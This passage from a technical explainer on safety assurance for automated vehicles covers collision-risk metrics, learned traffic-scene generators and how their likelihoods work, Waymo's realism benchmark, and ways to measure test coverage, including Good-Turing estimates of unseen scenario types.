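They tested a version trained only on German motorway traffic against 110 crashes, 2,481 near-crashes and 3,777 safe periods from SHRP2, an American study that fitted more than 3,300 cars with sensors. The share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.900, compared with 0.700 to 0.842 for four existing two-dimensional metrics and about 0.41 for random alarms. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the events, 81% of its alarms were correct. This implies false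 alarms in about one in seven safe periods, and safe periods are far more common on the road than in the test.

The test may also overstate how well every metric performs. SHRP2 does not record which road user each event involved, so the researchers identified the road user by a vote among the metrics and dropped events without a clear winner. Only 110 of the 282 usable crashes remained. Some of the others may have been dropped because the sensors missed the other road user, but crashes that the metrics did not detect would have been dropped too.

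Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, found that a metric that does well on one set of events may do worse on another. Using thresholds that catch at least 90% of dangerous events, they measured the average share of safe sequences that raised no false alarm. For two-dimensional time to collision, this share fell from 80% on crashes and near-crashes from an older study of 100 cars to 52% on SHRP2 crashes. For the learned score of Jiao and colleagues, it fell only from 83% to 77%, and for a model that Li and colleagues trained to judge which of two moments is more dangerous, it fell from 97% to 86%. Time to collision involves no training, so overfitting cannot explain its drop. The two sets had different drivers and equipment, and the second contained only crashes, which a metric that recognises near-crashes may be worse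 at recognising.

Li and colleagues also object to treating unusual spacing as danger. A rare arrangement of vehicles can be safe. Following another car closely at high speed can be hazardous, even though it may be common on a busy motorway.

Some researchers estimate crash probability from near misses by using extreme value theory to extrapolate from a metric's most extreme values to the point of collision, much as TNO extrapolates beyond its recorded cut-ins. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that applied this method to recordings from automated vehicles on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Crashes in which nobody reacted may not continue the pattern of near misses, since most near misses avoid becoming crashes because somebody reacts.

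### What a threshold adds to a safety claim

A threshold makes a test repeatable. For example, a maker might commit in advance to keeping required deceleration, computed with a 0.75-second delay, below 4 m/s² in every listed cut-in. Anyone with the test data can then check the result, and after a software update the maker can detect a loss of margin even without a collision. The limit means little unless the maker also states which road users it included and why it chose 4 m/s².

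A time-to-collision threshold cannot supply a crash rate. If time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds in 2% of test runs, the share on the road will depend on how often the tested situations occur there. How many of those encounters end in a crash will depend on how the particular ADS reacts in the last 1.5 seconds. That proportion cannot be estimated from data on human drivers, and a new ADS has too few crashes of its own to estimate it from. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, say that criticality metrics help testers find and prioritise scenarios but do not establish an ADS's safety on their own. A threshold also cannot establish coverage, because a test set that contains every scene below 2 seconds is complete only for the kind of danger that time to collision measures.

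Engineers who add a scenario with a low time to collision to a catalogue have chosen a hard case, and they can say which speeds and gap make it hard. A learned generator may produce the same low value through a modelling error. If it places two cars a metre apart with a closing speed of 20 m/s, the time to collision is 0.05 seconds, even if no real driving could have led to that scene. Selecting the most extreme values picks up such errors along with real dangers, so the tester has to remove the errors before counting any collision as a failure of the ADS.

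## How does a learned generator make a traffic scene, and what probability does it give it?

The number of road users changes from one traffic scene to the next, so a scene has no fixed list of parameters like the speeds and gap that describe a cut-in. One intersection might contain three cars, and another two buses, a cyclist and nine pedestrians. A learned generator therefore has to model a set of random size. The road users in the set depend on the map and on one another, since cars keep to lanes, queue at red lights and cannot occupy the same place. The order in which they are listed should not affect the scene's probability, because swapping the labels "car 1" and "car 2" leaves the scene the same.

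A generator that ignores these dependencies produces mostly unrealistic scenes. In *Conditional Permutation Invariant Flows*, Zwartsenberg, Ścibior and colleagues (2023) placed five squares independently at random in a space with three obstacles. Only 0.02% of the arrangements had no overlaps.

In 2015 Tim Wheeler, Mykel Kochenderfer and Philipp Robbel built an early statistical model of whole traffic scenes, a Bayesian network for straight motorways with several lanes. A Bayesian network splits one large probability distribution into smaller ones, each for one variable given a few others. For example, a car's speed might depend on the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In 2016 Wheeler and Kochenderfer added dependencies between lanes, and other researchers later extended the approach to a four-way intersection. Tan, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *SceneGen*, point out that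 these models assume road users follow set paths on the map, which pedestrians generally do not.

### SceneGen: one road user at a time

SceneGen, developed by Tan and colleagues at Uber's self-driving research group, dropped that assumption. Newer designs have replaced SceneGen, but it is still the clearest example because it calculates a scene's probability as a product that a reader can work out by hand.

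The model starts from a map and the state of the car that made the recording, and fills a square of 80 by 80 metres around that car. It adds road users one at a time. At each step a neural network takes an overhead image of the map and everything placed so far, and outputs distributions for the next road user's properties:

1. The class is vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or a stop token, which ends the scene.
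2. For the position, the network gives a probability to each of 320 × 320 cells, 25 cm wide. The program draws a cell and then a random point inside it.
3. The box consists of a width, a length and a heading. Pedestrians are single points and have no box.
4. The velocity has a separate probability of being exactly zero, since many vehicles are parked or waiting.

The density of one road user is therefore

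p(class) × p(position | class) × p(box | class, position) × p(velocity | class, position, box),

where every factor also depends on the map and on the road users already in the scene. Multiplying these densities together, along with the probability of the stop token, gives the density of the whole scene.

SceneGen adds road users from left to right and top to bottom, so each scene corresponds to a single sequence. Without a fixed order, the probability density of a scene would be a sum over every order in which the model could have added its road users, which is 479 million orders for a scene with twelve.

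Suppose a scene contains a moving car, which comes first in the order, and a parked one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Moving car | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Class is "vehicle" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Position, per m² | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| Width and length, per m² | 2 | 2 |
| Heading, per radian | 5 | 4 |
| Velocity | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.102 | 0.192 |

The moving car's cell has a probability of 0.002 and an area of 0.0625 m², which gives a density of 0.032 per square metre. Its velocity factor is the probability that it moves at all (0.8) times the densities of its speed (0.1) and direction (5). The parked car's 0.5 is the probability that it stands still. If the model then stops with probability 0.3, the density of the scene is 0.102 × 0.192 × 0.3, or 0.0059. The natural logarithm of this is −5.13. Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, here 5.13, for which lower is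 better. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this value over recorded scenes.

### What the number means

The 0.0059 is a probability density, not a 0.6% chance that the scene occurs, and its size depends on the units. The parked car changes the log-likelihood by −1.65 if positions are in metres and by −10.9 if they are in centimetres. Raw densities are therefore a poor way to compare a scene of two cars with a scene of ten. Tan and colleagues remove most of this effect by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of road users when they search recordings for unlikely scenes.

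Exposure also differs from density because it describes a whole set of similar scenes. To estimate how often cars follow with a gap under 10 metres, a tester would draw many samples and count the scenes that qualify. The result is a share of scenes for the given maps and starting states, not a rate per mile or hour.

### How SceneGen compared with hand-written generators

Tan and colleagues tested SceneGen on ATG4D, a set of recordings from North American cities. SceneGen's average negative log-likelihood was 59.86, against 210.80 for LayoutVAE, a learned model for arranging objects in images that they adapted to traffic scenes. The difference of 151 means that SceneGen gave a typical real scene a density about 10⁶⁵ times as high as LayoutVAE did. LayoutVAE is a variational autoencoder, so its exact likelihood is impractical to compute, and the researchers estimated it from 1,000 random samples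 per scene. Such estimates of the log-likelihood tend to be too low, so the true difference may be smaller. On a second dataset, Argoverse, the figures were 67.11 for SceneGen and 200.78 for LayoutVAE.

The hand-written generators in the comparison have no reported likelihood. The researchers instead measured how far the distribution of generated scenes was from that of real ones. In the ATG4D results below, zero means a perfect match. The "Overall" score compares features that a separate motion-prediction network extracts from each scene.

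| | Overall | Class | Size | Speed | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written lane rules | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Lane rules with learned corrections | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| LayoutVAE | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| SceneGen | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

SceneGen did best on three of the five measures. LayoutVAE matched the mix of classes better, and simple lane rules matched headings slightly better, presumably because most cars point along their lane. On Argoverse, the lane rules with learned corrections beat SceneGen on the overall measure by 0.11 to 0.14.

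The map provided much of SceneGen's accuracy. Without the map, the negative log-likelihood was 93.73, and adding only the lanes reduced this to 63.33. Adding traffic lights made the result slightly worse. Tan and colleagues suspect that their recordings showed the state of the lights too rarely for the model to learn from it.

SceneGen's scenes do not follow the probability density it learned. To avoid strange results, the program draws ten candidates for a property such as heading and keeps the most likely one. A heading from the least likely tenth of the distribution should appear in one draw out of ten, but under this rule it is kept only if all ten candidates are that unlikely, which happens once in ten billion times. The program also rejects vehicles that overlap. Compared with a single draw, keeping the best of ten raised the statistical distance between generated and real traffic from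 0.05 to 0.20 for class and roughly tripled it for speed. A tester who wants natural frequencies or unusual scenes would have to turn off the best-of-ten rule and accept more malformed scenes.

### From a snapshot to moving traffic

SceneGen produces only a snapshot, but a test needs road users that move and react. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the flaws of simpler methods. Cars that replay a recording seem far too aggressive, because they keep to their recorded path even if the ADS is now in the way. Cars that follow simple rules give way too readily.

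*TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) generates both the snapshot and the movement, using a model trained on Waymo's public recordings. It picks a short stretch of lane for each new vehicle, then draws the vehicle's position, heading, speed and size. For movement, a network predicts several paths for each vehicle and gives each path a probability. The program picks one, moves the vehicle along it briefly, then generates new paths. On average, 7.5% of the vehicles in a scenario collided when they followed a single nine-second path, compared with 4.9% when the program generated new paths every second.

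Feng and colleagues found that TrafficGen's vehicle placement was closer to real traffic than SceneGen's in position, heading, speed and size. TrafficGen stops once it has placed the number of vehicles the user set, so it provides probability densities for each vehicle's properties but no probability for the number of vehicles in a scene.

### Flows: moving every car at once

Zwartsenberg and colleagues avoid the need for an order by placing all the cars together. Their model starts with one random point per car. Each point consists of five numbers, for the car's position, size, shape and orientation. The points then drift for a fixed period of artificial time, which has nothing to do with driving, and their final values are the scene. The velocity of point i during the drift is

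g(xᵢ, map) + the sum of f(xᵢ, xⱼ, map) over all other cars j.

Neural networks compute both functions. In the trained model, g moves a car towards a sensible place on the road, and f mostly moves cars away from each other. Every car uses the same g and f, so relabelling the cars doesn't change the probability of the scene. This model is called a permutation-invariant continuous normalizing flow.

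The flow also has a density that a computer can calculate:

log density of the scene = log density of the starting points − total spreading along the way.

"Spreading" here is the integral of the divergence, which measures how quickly neighbouring points move apart. If the flow doubles all distances along one axis, the same probability covers twice the length, so the density halves and its logarithm falls by 0.69. To score a recorded scene, the program runs the flow backwards to find the starting points and adds up the spreading. The result is exact apart from small numerical errors, but it is a density for a given number of cars, because the model has no equivalent of SceneGen's stop token.

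In a test on roundabouts with seven cars, the flow had a negative log-likelihood of 6.5, against 11.0 for a SceneGen-style model that Zwartsenberg and colleagues built themselves. These numbers are not comparable with the 59.86 above because the data and the properties of the cars differ. A car was off the road or overlapped another in 20% of the flow's samples and 76% of the SceneGen-style model's. No scene in the training data had either fault, so all of these were errors.

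A version of the flow without g had a similar likelihood, 6.3, but 32% of its samples were faulty. Likelihood is a weak test for such faults. A model that assigns 20% of its probability to impossible scenes has 80% left for real ones, which lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.22. At 32% the reduction is 0.39, and the difference between these two reductions is smaller than the variation between training runs.

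### Diffusion models: from noise to traffic

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to recorded traffic in many small steps, until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse each step. To generate traffic, they start with pure noise and apply the network repeatedly. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) uses this method to generate the future accelerations and turns of all road users together. Its model also uses laser-scanner data from the recording car, which helps it reproduce behaviour that positions alone don't explain, such as a driver slowing down near a blind corner.

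A diffusion model can reach the same final scene through many sequences of noisy intermediate stages. Computing the exact likelihood would require adding up the probabilities of all these sequences, which is impractical, so engineers usually compute a lower bound instead. If the bound on a scene's log-likelihood is −80, the true value is −80 or higher, so a low bound does not prove the scene is unlikely. Engineers can also convert the trained model into a flow and compute a density as above. That density describes the converted flow's samples, which may differ slightly from the original model's.

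Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains the network to predict the direction from noise to data. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) use it in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* to build simulated drivers whose speed, caution and smoothness an engineer can adjust. Their training method never evaluates a likelihood, and they treat the resulting distribution as implicit, meaning they draw samples from it without calculating densities. In principle, one could calculate a density by integration for this kind of model too.

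Developers often steer these models while sampling. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues add a term that pushes samples away from each other, so that a batch contains more varied futures. Lu and colleagues steer the samples for their benchmark entry and then select from 128 candidates. Steering and selection can make the output more useful, but the samples no longer come from the distribution that the network learned. The share of near misses among them does not estimate how often the original model would produce one.

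### Token-based models: traffic as a sequence of choices

Token-based models generate traffic much as language models generate text. Developers define a vocabulary of short movements, such as "six metres straight ahead in half a second". At each step, a network gives a probability to every movement for every road user. The program draws one movement for each road user, updates the scene and repeats. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models in which one network moves everyone from those in which each road user has its own policy. If movements within a step are drawn independently, two cars may move into the same gap at once and can react to each other only at the next step.

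The likelihood is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of the chosen movements. With ten cars and 16 half-second steps, there are 160 choices. If each has a probability of 0.5, the whole eight seconds has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, even if nothing unusual happens. A tiny likelihood therefore indicates a rare event only if similar scenarios, with as many cars and steps, have much higher likelihoods.

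This likelihood is exact for the sequence of tokens, but it covers only the movement, not the starting scene, which usually comes from a recording. Tokens also only approximate real motion. If the vocabulary contains no violent swerve, the model cannot produce one in a single step, and a recorded one is replaced with the nearest available movement before the model scores it.

### How Waymo scores realism

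Most of the newer models are entered in Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant receives a map and about one second of recorded movement and must simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. A separate model must control the car that made the recording, so that a tester could later replace that model with a new version of the ADS.

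A realistic simulator should produce each outcome as often as it occurs in real traffic. Each recording contains only one real outcome, so the benchmark measures how likely that outcome is according to the 32 simulated ones. Montali and colleagues explain that estimating this likelihood for the full movement of every road user would involve too many dimensions, so the benchmark uses ten simpler features. Four describe speed and acceleration, three describe collisions and distances to other road users, and three describe road edges and red lights.

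Suppose a real car was travelling at 12 m/s three seconds into the recording. If 8 of the 32 simulated versions of that car have speeds in the same narrow band at that moment, the likelihood is about 8/32, or 0.25. The benchmark repeats this for each feature, road user and moment, and combines the results into a weighted average. Collisions count for more than most other features, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). Because the benchmark estimates likelihoods by counting simulations, it can compare models that cannot calculate a likelihood themselves.

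In Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' March 2026 comparison, AutoWorld scored 0.7865, followed by DecompGAIL (0.7864), SMART-R1 (0.7858), RLFTSim (0.7857) and TrajTok (0.7852). SMART-R1 and TrajTok are token-based. Older diffusion models scored 0.70 to 0.72, and Lu and colleagues' model scored 0.7145. Cars that keep a constant velocity score 0.3985. The recorded future scores 0.8330, although Lu and colleagues took this figure from a 2024 paper and Waymo has since revised the metric. Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards on its *Challenges* page remain open.

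### Why a good score tells us little about rare events

The top models score close to real traffic, which is good evidence that they reproduce ordinary driving but very weak evidence about crashes and other rare events.

The data contain too few crashes. Montali and colleagues describe 103,354 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours in total. At the human rate of about one crash per 13,000 hours, we would expect one car to have about 0.04 crashes in that time. Even if ten other moving cars were always in view, we would expect only about half a crash in the entire dataset.

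Averaging then hides any rare events. Suppose one in every 10,000 test scenes contains an event that a generator never produces, and the generator scores zero on each of those scenes. Its average falls by about 0.00008, which is less than the difference between first and second place.

Using 32 samples also limits precision. A generator that produces an event in one of every 1,000 futures will include it in a batch of 32 only about 3% of the time, so from a single scene the benchmark can hardly distinguish that generator from one that produces the event once in a million futures. The benchmark also scores the features separately, so a model can get the usual speeds and distances right while combining them in ways real drivers do not.

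Other tests show that a model with a higher realism score can still have a worse collision rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a token-based model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than simulated drivers that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds measurements for all moving road users, because Waymo's benchmark scores only a selection of them. Some developers also train directly on the benchmark's realism score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), where it is the reward. A high score for that model is therefore weaker evidence of realism in general.

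Collision rates in generated traffic are still far too high. On nuPlan, another driving dataset, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a collision rate of 8.14% for AutoWorld in eight-second simulations, compared with about 24% for the best earlier models. When a rule-based planner controlled one of the cars, that car had a collision rate of 10.48% with the simulated road users. Real cars crash far less often, so most of these simulated crashes must come from errors in the traffic model or the planner.

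### The Waymo World Model

The models described so far produce positions and movements. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates what the vehicle's cameras and lidar (laser scanners) would record. A test can therefore include the part of the ADS that recognises objects, as well as the part that decides how to drive. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data.

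Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the Waymo vehicle drives, for instance to check whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the Waymo vehicle's sensors would have recorded there.

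Waymo says its generator is meant to prepare its ADS for rare and complex situations before it meets them on the road, including some that its fleet has never encountered. It also describes the result as "a more rigorous safety benchmark" and expects it to help the service expand to new places. A generator trained only on the fleet's recordings would have little basis for producing situations the fleet has never encountered, such as meeting an elephant.

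Waymo's announcement gives no likelihoods or exposures for these scenes. Genie 3's training videos would be a poor source for estimating them, because people film and share elephants far more often than they meet them while driving. A test with the simulated elephant can reveal a possible failure, but it cannot be used to estimate the crash rate without knowing how often elephants stand in the road.

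## Can either approach support a claim of coverage?

Manufacturers seeking approval have to argue that their tests cover the ODD. Expressing coverage as a percentage requires deciding what it is a percentage of, and engineers use "coverage" for percentages of several different things.

Coverage of listed conditions is the share of items on a list, such as "cut-in" or "rain at night", that appear in at least one test. Coverage of parameter ranges is the share of a scenario type's range, such as gaps from 2 to 60 metres, that the tests reach. Testers usually divide the range into bins and count the bins that contain a test. Coverage of real exposure is the share of encounters in the ODD that resemble a tested one. An encounter is a single real occurrence of a scenario.

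In a hypothetical ODD, engineers list four entries, which are cut-ins by day, cut-ins by night, crossing pedestrians by day and crossing pedestrians by night. These make up 70%, 25%, 4% and 0.6% of all real encounters, respectively, and the remaining 0.4% are of unlisted types. Each entry has ten parameter bins. Test set A includes one bin from each entry, and that bin holds a fifth of the entry's real encounters. Test set B includes all ten bins of both cut-in entries and nothing else.

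| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed entries tested | 100% | 50% |
| Parameter bins tested | 10% | 50% |
| Real encounters in a tested bin | 20% | 95% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 100% coverage for set A and 95% for set B, even though set A omits four fifths of real encounters and set B includes no test of whether the ADS stops for a person.

A set of test runs can cover every bin of each parameter and still miss most combinations of them. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage on each of five parameters after more than 1,000 runs with pedestrians and cyclists. The parameters were divided into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins. Each run fills one bin of every parameter, so nine well-chosen runs could have achieved the same score. The bins form 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can reach at most 6.6% of them.

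Counting pairs of bins is a compromise between counting single bins and counting every combination. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds selected pairs to its coverage score because failures often depend on context and behaviour together. For the five parameters above, 1,000 runs could cover all 485 pairs of bins, but they could still miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

### Measuring a scenario database

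TNO, which runs the StreetWise database, has also studied how to measure how well such a database covers an ODD. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed four metrics in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* and tried them on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the ADS and sorted the events around it into ten scenario categories.

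Their tag-based metric starts from the ODD. Tags mark relevant details, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside in the left lane. If N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag in a given category, the metric is

sum of min(n, N) over all combinations / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 combinations, each of which earns full credit once it has n examples. The rarest combination had 12 examples, so coverage was 100% for any n up to 12. For n = 100, the published counts give 96.6%. Most of the shortfall comes from lane changes by the ADS while another vehicle was alongside or also changing lane. None of the tags concerns weather, light or road layout, so even 100% coverage would leave those parts of an ODD unexamined.

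The other three metrics start from the recordings and check how much of them the categories describe. With M(t) as the number of scenarios under way at moment t, time-based coverage is

sum of min(n, M(t)) over all moments / (n × number of moments).

For n = 1, the categories covered about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was present or none fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise coverage to 100%. The researchers warn that vague categories can also reach 100%. For example, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would together cover every moment, even if they left out the path of a relevant vehicle.

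Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users that have a main role in at least one scenario. It reached 100% only when "relevant" meant vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It fell substantially when vehicles in other lanes or behind the ADS also counted, because few of the categories gave them a main role. The last metric is the average share of a road user's relevant time that is spent in a scenario. A car that is relevant for ten seconds but in a scenario for only four contributes 0.4 to the average.

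Unlike the tag-based metric, these three can reveal a gap in a list of categories. But they depend on the software that detects scenarios, and false detections raise the score. They also cannot reveal what the recordings lack. The highD recordings, for example, contain only cars and trucks.

TNO did this work within SUNRISE, a European project on safety assurance for automated vehicles. In the project's review of scenario metrics, de Gelder and colleagues sort coverage metrics by whether the result is a percentage and whether 100% is achievable in practice, two conditions that researchers at the University of York proposed in 2015. Metrics that meet both conditions generally require someone to fix a list of states, regions or tags before testing, so they cannot detect anything missing from it.

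A metric by Glasmacher and colleagues gives up the second condition. It represents each scenario by an ellipsoid in the space of parameters and calculates

volume covered so far / volume that unlimited data would cover.

The denominator is extrapolated from how the covered volume grows as scenarios accumulate, assuming that the growth follows a Weibull curve. The coverage estimate reaches 100% only with infinite data, which is realistic, but it depends on the chosen curve and accounts only for the recorded parameters.

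Testers who follow SUNRISE's framework are also expected to set coverage targets and stopping rules in advance. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to a truck reversing into a loading dock, a deliberately limited ODD. Even in an ODD this narrow, the tester needs to argue explicitly that no significant gaps remain.

Makers can also improve their coverage by shrinking the ODD. DGITM's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* (2024), a method document from the French government's transport directorate, calls the risk "streetlight syndrome". If a maker may exclude the hazards its ADS cannot handle, the ADS is safe by definition. A maker can reasonably exclude snow, because the ADS can be designed not to start in it, but not pedestrians who step out suddenly on roads where people walk.

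### Estimating what nobody has seen

We can estimate how much of real traffic belongs to types missing from a set of recordings, even though nobody can list those types. The estimate uses the number of types that appear exactly once in the recordings. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

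Let pᵢ be the share of real encounters that belong to type i, and suppose a car records n independent encounters. The chance that type i never appears is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected share of traffic that belongs to unseen types is therefore

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that type i appears exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n encounters could be the one. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, f₁:

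E(f₁) = n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = n × U(n − 1).

If we remove one encounter from a set of n, its type is new to the rest of the set only if it appeared exactly once. This is true of f₁ of the n encounters, where f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. So f₁/n, the Good-Turing estimate, estimates the unseen share after n − 1 encounters, which for large n is practically the same as after n. It doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

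If 40 types appeared exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the estimated share of future encounters that will be of types not yet seen is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, the standard error of that estimate is roughly √(40 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. For the least favourable mix of types, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error at about 0.6/n, where n is the number of encounters. Here that gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points.

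An unseen share of 0.4% can still matter for safety. A car that has 20 encounters an hour would meet an unseen type every 12.5 hours on average. If an ADS crashed in one of every 1,000 encounters with unseen types, it would crash once every 12,500 hours from this cause alone, which is about the human rate for all crashes.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a related method to decide when to stop collecting data. They add an imaginary undiscovered type to the known ones and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every type at least once, a version of the coupon collector's problem. In one invented motorway example with 45 known types and an imaginary type with a share of one in 10,000, it took 46,561 encounters to be 99% sure of seeing them all. The example had 50,000 encounters, so data collection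 could stop.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than the rest, the answer is close to the rule of three, which at 99% confidence gives 4.6/0.0001, or 46,000 encounters. Like the rule of three, this method limits how common any single missing type can be, but many rarer types can still add up to a larger share. For example, 1,000 types that each make up one in 250,000 encounters have a combined share of 0.4%. In 10,000 encounters, about 38 of these types would appear exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would reflect their combined share.

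### What the estimate assumes

The derivation treats encounters as independent draws, which recorded encounters often aren't. If a lorry sheds its load and 30 recorded cars pass the debris, a type that occurred once appears 30 times, so it drops out of f₁ and lowers the estimate. The highD experiment has this problem in principle, because each vehicle took a turn as the ADS and one event could be counted from several viewpoints. Counting each event once helps, as does recording on many days and roads.

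The method of sorting encounters into types must also stay fixed, and the result depends heavily on it. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort three-second stretches of highD into categories, then applied the method of Hauer and colleagues. To be 95% sure of having seen every category, plus a hypothetical one with a share of one in 1,000, they needed 3,853 examples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set of 9,841 examples met that standard with 64 categories but was far too small with 128 or 253. They had also balanced the data so that about two thirds of the examples led to a lane change, so the category shares don't reflect how often each category occurs in natural driving.

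Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same dependence in data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities by body tilt and intensity of movement, the same recordings produced 78 types, and a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. They suggest counting every type with fewer than a chosen number of examples as a blind spot, and weighting each by the harm it could cause. This makes sense for traffic, since one recorded wrong-way driver gives engineers little idea of how wrong-way drivers behave.

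No level of detail is right for every ADS. A category is narrow enough if the ADS handles everything inside it in the same way. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle in front, which is a relevant detail only if the ADS responds to it. A maker that chooses the categories after seeing the estimate can make that estimate as low as it likes.

The last assumption is that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in mountains.

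### Applying the same test to a generator

A learned generator can supply a million encounters overnight, but they don't solve the shortage of data. A Good-Turing estimate from generated samples measures the unseen share of the generator's own output rather than of real traffic.

Suppose developers train a generator on the 10,000 encounters above, and it produces only the recorded types, each at its recorded share. Each of the 40 types seen once then has a probability of one in 10,000, so a million samples will contain it about 100 times. Almost certainly no type will appear exactly once, which makes the estimate from these samples zero. Yet about 0.4% of real encounters belong to types that the generator cannot produce.

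More generally, if qᵢ is the generator's probability for type i, the estimate after n samples approaches

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The real gap is at least the sum of pᵢ over all types with qᵢ = 0, and no amount of sampling changes it. A type with a tiny but positive qᵢ has nearly the same problem. If qᵢ is one in a billion, a million samples will contain it with a probability of only 0.1%.

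A generator may produce types of encounter that its training data lacked. To find out, developers need real recordings kept out of training. They can sort the recorded encounters into types and count how many have no match among the generated samples. If all of 10,000 independent encounters have a match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of real encounters lack one. Engineers could check a catalogue against the same encounters. In both cases the evidence of coverage comes from real driving, and its strength depends on the amount of driving recorded.

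### Do traffic models drop behaviour?

A mode is a group of similar outcomes, such as "the left car goes first", and a model drops a mode if it never produces any outcome in that group. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) looked for dropped modes in AgentFormer, a model that predicts how all the vehicles in a scene will move together. They used 41 encounters in which two vehicles' paths crossed or merged. At each moment, they simulated whether comfortable acceleration and braking would still let either vehicle go first without a collision.

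AgentFormer makes five joint predictions, each six seconds long. At 69.8% of the moments when both orders were still possible, its predictions left out at least one of them. The order that occurred was missing at 10.7% of those moments. In two of the 41 encounters, that order was still missing just before the outcome became inevitable.

Some of these omissions come from the limit of five predictions. A model that Hugenholtz and colleagues built with access to the vehicles' real paths also left out a possible order at 18.6% of the moments, because a crowded scene has more combinations than five predictions can cover. Some of the omitted orders may also be very unlikely. Still, a tester who generated traffic with a model that leaves out possible orders would rarely see the less common ones, and the ADS might never face a driver who fails to yield.

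The problem can get worse when developers add generated scenes to the training data for a model's next version, as they sometimes do. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes image generators retrained on a mixture of real images and their own output. In such generators, overall measures for a rare category can stay stable or even rise while its most characteristic examples disappear. Similarly, a traffic model might keep generating pedestrians in the road but stop generating ones who run.

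### Likelihood, precision and recall

Held-out likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to recordings it was not trained on, can fail to reveal dropped modes. A density of zero for any recorded scene would make the average log-likelihood minus infinity, but most models spread a little density almost everywhere. Suppose the density is too low by a factor of e⁵⁰ for 0.4% of held-out scenes. The average log-likelihood falls by 0.004 × 50, or 0.2, which is hard to notice when the average is around −60, as it was for SceneGen. Developers can learn more from the individual scenes with the lowest scores. Even a good likelihood does not guarantee that a mode appears in the samples, because rules such as SceneGen's best-of-ten selection can remove it afterwards.

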